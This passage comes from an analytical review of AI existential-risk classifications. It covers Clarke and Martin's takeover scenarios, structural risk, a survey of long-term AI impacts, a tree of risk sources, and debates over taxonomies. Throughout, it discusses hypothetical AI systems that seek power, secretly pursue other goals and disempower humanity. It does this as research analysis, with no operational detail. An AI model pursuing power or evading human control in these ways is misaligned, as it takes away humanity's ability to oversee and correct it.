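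In later comments on a similar argument, Martin questioned an assumption behind the slow scenarios, doubting that competition would reliably push humanity into something like Production Web. He argued that if AI systems follow instructions in the short term, regulators can use them to predict where the economy is heading, and a political candidate can ask one whether current policies will kill everyone in 20 years. The machine economy might also spend a small share of its resources on keeping humans content, which would make extinction less certain than the 2021 post suggested. He still expected strong pressure to delegate decisions to AI. His objections are weaker if progress is very fast or if the systems are secretly pursuing other goals, because people could not then rely on AI for help.

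### Objections to the takeover posts

Clarke and Martin warned that they might have misread other people's scenarios, and one correction came from Joe Carlsmith. Clarke and Martin had described his long report on the risk from power-seeking AI as an elaboration of part 2. Shah objected that the report applied to all their scenarios, though arguably not to the multipolar ones. One of the authors partly agreed but excluded brain in a box, because the report seemed to assume that people would have time to decide whether to deploy a dangerous system. Shah replied that declining to assume very fast progress is different from assuming slow progress.

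Carlsmith agreed with Shah. He had meant his analysis to cover basically all of these situations, whether fast or slow, unipolar or multipolar, and outer- or inner-misaligned, as long as the systems end up seeking power and this leads to catastrophe. He added that parts of the report were aimed at people who thought everything would be fine without a "brain in a box". DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) later classified the report in a similar way, under a combination of faulty training objectives and goals that generalise badly. If Carlsmith is right, the three variables describe how a takeover would unfold, but the case for expecting one depends mainly on the power-seeking that the scenarios share.

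Another commenter objected that sorting only bad outcomes hid the soft boundary between takeover and peaceful coexistence. Flash economy, for example, is not far from more hopeful visions in which AI systems earn resources by providing services that others want. The commenter also pointed out that people had once expected Standard Oil, IBM and other giants to dominate the economy indefinitely, and that competition and innovation had usually prevented this.

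One author conceded that the boundaries were blurred, particularly in part 1, where something like modern civilisation might survive. But the author expected most futures to fall into two groups, because humans either keep control or lose more and more of it. The author also thought old monopolies were a poor comparison, since no nonhuman actors were seeking power through them. The author accepted that if alignment is hackable enough, people could withhold resources from misbehaving systems, and a world with many AI systems could remain good indefinitely. Whether a scenario like AAFS ends in takeover or coexistence then depends on how well the fixes keep working, which neither side claimed to know.

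### Risks that come from incentives

The takeover scenarios assume competitive pressure. Clarke and Jess Whittlestone looked at this pressure more generally in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (January 2022). People often divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses it maliciously. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had argued in Lawfare that this division misses harms that arise from the competitive environment around AI, such as damage to nuclear deterrence. They called for a "structural perspective" on risk.

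Clarke and Whittlestone emphasised the word "perspective". Taking a structural perspective means asking how incentives make harm more likely, even when the people involved are competent and mean well. They compared this to preventing avalanches. Many hikers could set one off, so making the trails less steep may be more effective than stopping each hiker. Because anyone can examine any risk this way, they thought it made little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, and better to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk.

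They did find two useful groups of examples. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber's engineers disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overly cautious beside its competitors. Part 1 and AAFS also belong here, because competent people without bad intentions hand over control to stay competitive. The second group is other dangers that AI makes worse. For example, AI might help states locate each other's hidden nuclear launchers, which would weaken deterrence and make war more likely. These dangers go beyond takeover, since no AI system needs goals of its own.

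A commenter liked the two groups but objected that the post still treated the Uber crash partly as an accident, when the engineers had probably known that their choice made the car less safe. Clarke mostly agreed. He now thought that the idea of structural risk mainly added confusing abstraction, and that it was enough to remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of all three. Another suggestion in the comments was to borrow the legal scale that runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. This would describe the engineers better, but it grades individual blame, and the purpose of the structural perspective was to look beyond that.

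Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommended the post as a good primer but did not adopt the distinction, and wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone had said that people could define a category of mainly structural risks, but warned that its boundaries would be vague.

### Five long-term impacts

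In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone started from AI's effects on society instead of from catastrophe. They searched the literature for impacts that could last many generations: changes in the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction, lock-in, and other permanent changes in how good the world is. They grouped these impacts into five areas and considered benefits as well as risks.

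| Area | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Clean energy, slower ageing | Easier design of dangerous pathogens | Probably large effects, but unclear whether good or bad |
| Cooperation | Better translation, more credible commitments between states | Accidental escalation, weaker nuclear deterrence | Harm more likely on the current trajectory |
| Power | Economic growth that reduces poverty | A small group gains control and keeps it | More extreme concentration a real possibility |
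| Epistemics (how societies form beliefs) | Earlier warning of epidemics, better reasoning tools | Mass persuasion, less trust in any source | More reasons for concern than optimism |
| Values | Faster moral progress, more deliberate control of the future | AI takeover, value erosion | Humanity could gain or lose control |

AI takeover is only part of one area in this classification. The section on power also covers the possibility that humans use AI to take over. This could happen suddenly, if one group gains far more powerful systems than anyone else, or gradually, if people can no longer earn a living from work and the owners of AI systems control the future. AI would also help such a group stay in power, because it can reliably pursue the same goals for a very long time.

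Value erosion is a less familiar danger, in which competition rather than anyone's values shapes the future. Clarke and Whittlestone gave the example of Japan, which largely gave up firearms for over 200 years but had to readopt them after 1853 to resist the West, against the values of its own elite. Competition among biological humans can erode wellbeing only so far, because people need some minimum of it to keep competing. Digital people (computer simulations of conscious people) might have no such limit. They could come under pressure to edit their own preferences and become ever more productive, until little of value remained in their lives. AI could cause this by removing the limit, even if it didn't make competition any fiercer.

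The paper covers benefits, which partly answers the complaint that Clarke's work sorted only bad outcomes. But its assessments depend on what other people had written. Clarke and Whittlestone had particular trouble finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way, and they noted that researchers had not explored in depth how AI could be used for cooperation. The shortage of hopeful arguments may reflect researchers' interests as much as AI's potential.

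### The 2022 tree

Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, returned to existential catastrophe with a tree diagram of its possible sources. He called it a quick attempt and did not consider it fully satisfying. It has four main branches:

- **Misaligned power-seeking AI**, which permanently disempowers humanity.
- **AI makes other sources of existential risk worse.**
  - *Dystopia:* stable totalitarianism, value erosion, or a "lame" future in which people lock in mediocre values or institutions without enough reflection.
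  - *Dangerous technology:* for example, an engineered pathogen that kills everyone, or a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers.
- **AI makes risk factors worse.** Conflict and poor collective reasoning may not end humanity's potential themselves, but they make it harder to deal with other threats.
- **Conflict between powerful AI systems that causes vast suffering.** A system might, for instance, threaten to create digital people who suffer in order to get its way.

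All seven takeover scenarios fit into the first branch. The other branches cover much of what the 2020 survey had left under "war", "misuse" and "other". The tree also separates what could destroy humanity's future from what only makes its destruction more likely. A drawback of this distinction is that the same kind of event can appear in two branches. A war belongs in the second branch if it causes extinction or permanent collapse, and in the third if it only destroys trust between countries.

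A commenter named Mauricio proposed changing the two middle branches. He suggested renaming the dystopia group "long-term AI misuse", since "AI-enabled dystopia" could describe almost everything in the diagram, and moving dangerous technology to the risk factors. He also preferred "authoritarianism" to "totalitarianism", which often implies more specific features such as a large political party. Clarke agreed with most of this but wanted to keep dangerous technology where it was, because he had meant cases in which the technology itself is the immediate cause of the catastrophe. He admitted that the boundary was fuzzy, and Mauricio accepted the point.

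The new name for the dystopias, "misuse", also doesn't fit all of them. In a footnote, Clarke had matched them to three types from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*: totalitarianism is a dystopia that some people enforce on others, the "lame" future is one that people want, and value erosion is one that nobody wants. "Misuse" suits totalitarianism well enough, but value erosion can happen without anyone misusing AI.

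## Who used the classifications, and what critics said about classifying scenarios

Clarke and Martin themselves made the most substantial later use of this work. Other writers mostly linked to it in passing, and AI safety courses assigned Clarke's overview of AI governance instead of his work on risk scenarios.

### The governance overview

Clarke wrote *The longtermist AI governance landscape* in January 2022 for people new to the field. He guessed that around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long-term future. He divided their work into four kinds, the first three of which run from foundational to applied:

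- **Strategy research:** identifying high-level goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI.
- **Tactics research:** finding plans that would achieve those goals. For example, a way of sharing the benefits of AI widely might reduce the incentive to race.
- **Policy work:** turning plans into precise recommendations, persuading governments or companies to adopt them, and carrying them out. One example is keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.
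- **Field-building:** bringing in new people and making the field more effective.

Risk scenarios matter mainly for strategy. Clarke wrote that if most of the existential risk comes from misaligned AI agents, governance should focus on influencing the first organisations to build them. He cited the 2020 survey, along with another on the total amount of risk, to show that researchers disagree widely about questions that affect which goals to pursue. He used the 2020 survey to argue for more strategy research, though the results were his own and this was the kind of work he did.

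He also thought that, given this uncertainty, policy work should mostly aim at measures that would help with many problems, such as government monitoring of AI development. The survey supports this advice better than it would support focusing on any one danger, because the advice does not depend on which scenario is most likely.

Clarke acknowledged that the four categories were a simplification. A commenter pointed out that many of the organisations he listed were not mainly motivated by long-term risks, and Clarke agreed. Another commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation, and asked for case studies from fields such as climate change.

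### An attempt to derive priorities from the survey

In March 2023, a reader named Maxime Riché went further than Clarke by calculating priorities from the survey's probabilities. In a comment under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, he matched each scenario to a field of work that could make it less likely. He considered only the importance of each problem, not how many people already worked on it or how hard progress was. By this measure, work on cooperation was half as valuable as work on the hard version of AI alignment, and work on partial or naive alignment was just as valuable.

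Clarke doubted that anyone could reasonably draw such conclusions, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields do not correspond to scenarios one to one. For example, some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He also thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful than comparing broad headings such as "improving cooperation".

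Riché replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across several fields and improve the estimates, but not a reason to discard the survey unless someone had better information. He thought the three takeover scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse. He accepted that a more precise model would help, but said that broad comparisons took far less effort. He asked whether the survey at least showed that alignment, governance, cooperation and limiting misuse were within a factor of ten of each other in importance. Clarke did not reply to this in the thread.

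The lack of a one-to-one match undermines Riché's calculation the most. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 50% chance of being a takeover and a 12% chance of being a war, and that better cooperation would reduce each by a tenth. Counting only the effect on war would give a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, when the full reduction is 6.2 points, about five times as much.

Riché's final question is harder to dismiss. Someone who trusts all the respondents equally could reasonably average their answers, and the averages are close together. But averages can hide disagreement. If half of researchers are sure the main danger is war and the other half are sure it is misuse, the two dangers get the same average even though nobody thinks they are equally important.

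There is no clear evidence that a funder or institute has used *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to set its priorities. GovAI's annual report for 2021 and the Legal Priorities Project's for 2022 both link to the survey, but the links may only record that the work exists.

### Reading lists

In the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, small groups met weekly to discuss set readings. Richard Ngo's 2022 syllabus, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, listed Clarke's governance overview as an optional 15-minute reading for week 7. Ngo also used the overview's categories to explain that the week's governance readings covered strategy, tactics and field-building, but not policy work.

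Ngo did not include Clarke's work in week 3, which covered risk scenarios. "What failure looks like" was core reading that week, and Critch's multipolar stories and Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" were optional. The syllabus therefore directed students to most of the original scenarios, but not to Clarke and Martin's comparison or the survey.

BlueDot Impact, the organisation that now runs these courses, also linked to the overview in a later version of the alignment course, to explain the difference between strategy and implementation. A personal copy of the governance course's reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, includes Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* in the core content for week 8, on careers, and the overview in week 9, part of a project track on field-building. The two weeks on catastrophic risks and AI safety used readings by other authors.

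The organiser has removed the old reading list from the original announcement, *AI Governance Course*, so it is unclear whether earlier versions of the governance course included anything by Clarke. It is also unclear whether any of his pieces are still in use. *Proposals to Govern AI*, a unit of a newer BlueDot Impact course, includes readings such as "A Narrow Path" and "AI governance needs a theory of victory".

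### Martin's report on misuse

The survey had a larger role in Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London. The report examines catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI rather than from AI takeover. Going by the medians, survey respondents had given about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other", and Martin wanted to explore this less studied part.

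He had access to everything respondents wrote under "other", most of which has never been published. Their answers included failures in the interaction between automated systems, unintended consequences of automating infrastructure, and the gradual erosion of values. Martin thought "misuse" was too narrow to cover these, so he replaced the survey's three categories with four:

- **War:** AI causes or worsens a war that leads to a global catastrophe or human extinction.
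- **Totalitarianism:** a group with a harmful ideology uses AI to dominate nearly everyone.
- **Decay:** AI makes civilisation more fragile, for example through social unrest, failing infrastructure or the spread of dangerous weapons, without a single destructive war or takeover.
- **Non-anthropocentric disasters:** the future looks acceptable on the surface but is much worse than it could have been, for example because animals continue to suffer.

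Martin assigned scenarios to these categories with a series of questions. The first is whether humans go extinct and, if so, whether weapons killed them directly. The second is whether a stable social order permanently limits human potential and, if so, whether it looks dystopian. These questions miss some cases, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation that some people survive, where humans are not extinct and no stable order limits their potential. Clarke's 2022 tree includes this possibility, as a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers.

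"Decay" also includes risks that call for very different precautions, such as a terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen, mass unemployment and addictive technology.

Martin scored scenarios from 1 to 10 on their likelihood and on their chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He said the scores reflected intuition, not rigorous evidence. He considered war the biggest threat because it was moderately plausible and had clear routes to massive destruction. Totalitarianism seemed less plausible to him than war, and decay more plausible than either, but he saw no obvious path from decay to an existential catastrophe except through the spread of dangerous weapons.

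He hoped the report would inform decisions such as which capabilities AI companies should agree not to build and which customers they should turn away. It also gives an example of why a list of dangers does not lead directly to a list of remedies. Surveillance might be necessary to stop terrorists from using AI to build weapons, but it could become permanent and help bring about totalitarianism.

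Martin wrote that he had described versions of every scenario raised in the survey. This overstates his coverage, since he excluded takeover and put non-anthropocentric disasters outside the report's scope. He also dated the survey to 2019, a year too early.

### Summaries, links and resemblances

Scott Alexander's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the survey and includes some results missing from the authors' own summary. The median respondent put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents in government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, and those in technical work were more concerned about the difficulty of alignment. Alexander estimated from the graphs that the difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. If so, the averages that Riché used depended partly on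 which professions the authors had invited.

Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank higher, since people might cause a catastrophe with AI before the more speculative scenarios became possible. He concluded that researchers' concerns had diversified and that they had no unified picture of what would go wrong. He also read the survey as showing that most people working on alignment put the chance of extinction from unaligned AI at about 10%. That estimate seems too high, because the 10% also covered wars, misuse and outcomes short of extinction. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios only half of the probability, which suggests a figure closer to 5%.

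Other uses were smaller. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, linked to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* in his December 2021 overviews of the field. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches terms from 14 works, including Clarke and Martin's post *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*. AI Impacts warned that the matched terms are closely related but not identical, and that some are steps in an argument while others are items on a list of problems.

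Similarities between Clarke's work and later writing are weak evidence of influence, because both often draw on Christiano. For example, DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* suggests that the society in part 1 might not be much worse than one run by company shareholders or corrupt officials. Clarke discussed the same comparison in 2020, but it comes from Christiano's original post. The review links to two other overviews without naming them, and it is unclear whether either is by Clarke and Martin.

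The same caution applies to two prominent works from 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover, and *AI 2027* is a detailed story about a race to build advanced AI. Researchers were writing about both dangers before Clarke classified them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was also the source of one of the seven scenarios that Clarke and Martin compared.

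### Rival ways of dividing the risks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several other classifications. One divides AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and another into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper calls the coverage and categorisation of risks in this literature "fairly subjective".

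This general complaint applies to the 2020 survey. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave respondents three options for takeover and one for misuse. If takeover had been a single option, the main result might have been that researchers considered it by far the most likely danger, rather than that no scenario stood out.

People who classify scenarios also have to decide what each scenario says before they can sort it. DeepMind's researchers grouped scenarios by the technical cause of misalignment and by the path to catastrophe, such as power-seeking by AI systems or interactions between many systems. They noted that Christiano's part 1 was ambiguous about power-seeking, and that his later comments suggested he had meant to include it. But they analysed a version without it, partly because that version differed most from the other scenarios. Clarke and Martin instead assumed that part 1 involved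 capable, goal-directed systems. The two classifications therefore cover different versions of part 1, and DeepMind's choice makes the scenarios look more distinct than Christiano probably intended.

*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* says DeepMind's classification is inadequate because it does not accurately represent the technical causes in some scenarios. Its remedy is a more detailed description of each scenario. Shah had made a similar complaint about how Clarke and Martin described Carlsmith's report.

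Adding detail to a classification multiplies the number of scenarios. A commenter under the survey was building a list of "dimensions" of AI scenarios, such as the speed of progress and the type of AI, with three or four possible values for each. This produced tens of millions of combinations, which the commenter hoped to narrow down by asking people to rate the separate components. Sixteen variables with three values each give 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. Clarke and Martin avoided this problem by starting with seven published stories and looking for the few variables that separated them, but their variables work best for dangers that someone has already written about.

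### What makes a classification useful

Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in their 2023 taxonomy of large-scale AI risks that many exhaustive taxonomies are possible, and that some are useful, particularly if they reveal new risks or practical approaches to safety. They were not writing about Clarke, but his classifications can be judged by the same standard.

The takeover posts are useful for identifying new risks, since Martin produced four new scenarios by varying the characteristics of the old ones. They are less useful for practical approaches. They explain what would have to be true for each scenario to happen, which could help someone choose between policies, but neither the posts nor the 2022 tree recommends any. Critch and Russell's own taxonomy classifies harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those people or organisations are united, and whether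 they act deliberately. This draws attention to who might prevent the harm, whereas much of Clarke's tree is organised by what finally goes wrong.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that standard accounts of existential risk concentrate on "decisive" risks, in which advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe. She says they neglect "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

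This is only partly true of Clarke's work. His first analysis was about a gradual loss of influence with no definite turning point, and his tree has a branch for AI making risk factors worse. But a tree puts each danger on a separate branch, so it does not show how several moderate harms could combine into a catastrophe. Martin's "compounding disasters" scenario does, although it ends in an AI takeover.

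Martin's misuse report also contains a possible reply to Kasirzadeh. He considered "decay" from accumulating harms highly plausible, but doubted that most of these harms would lead to an existential catastrophe. Anyone answering him would have to explain why a weakened society could not recover. Clarke had tried to explain this for part 1 with mechanisms such as dependency and deskilling, but he had not applied them to a society failing in several ways at once.
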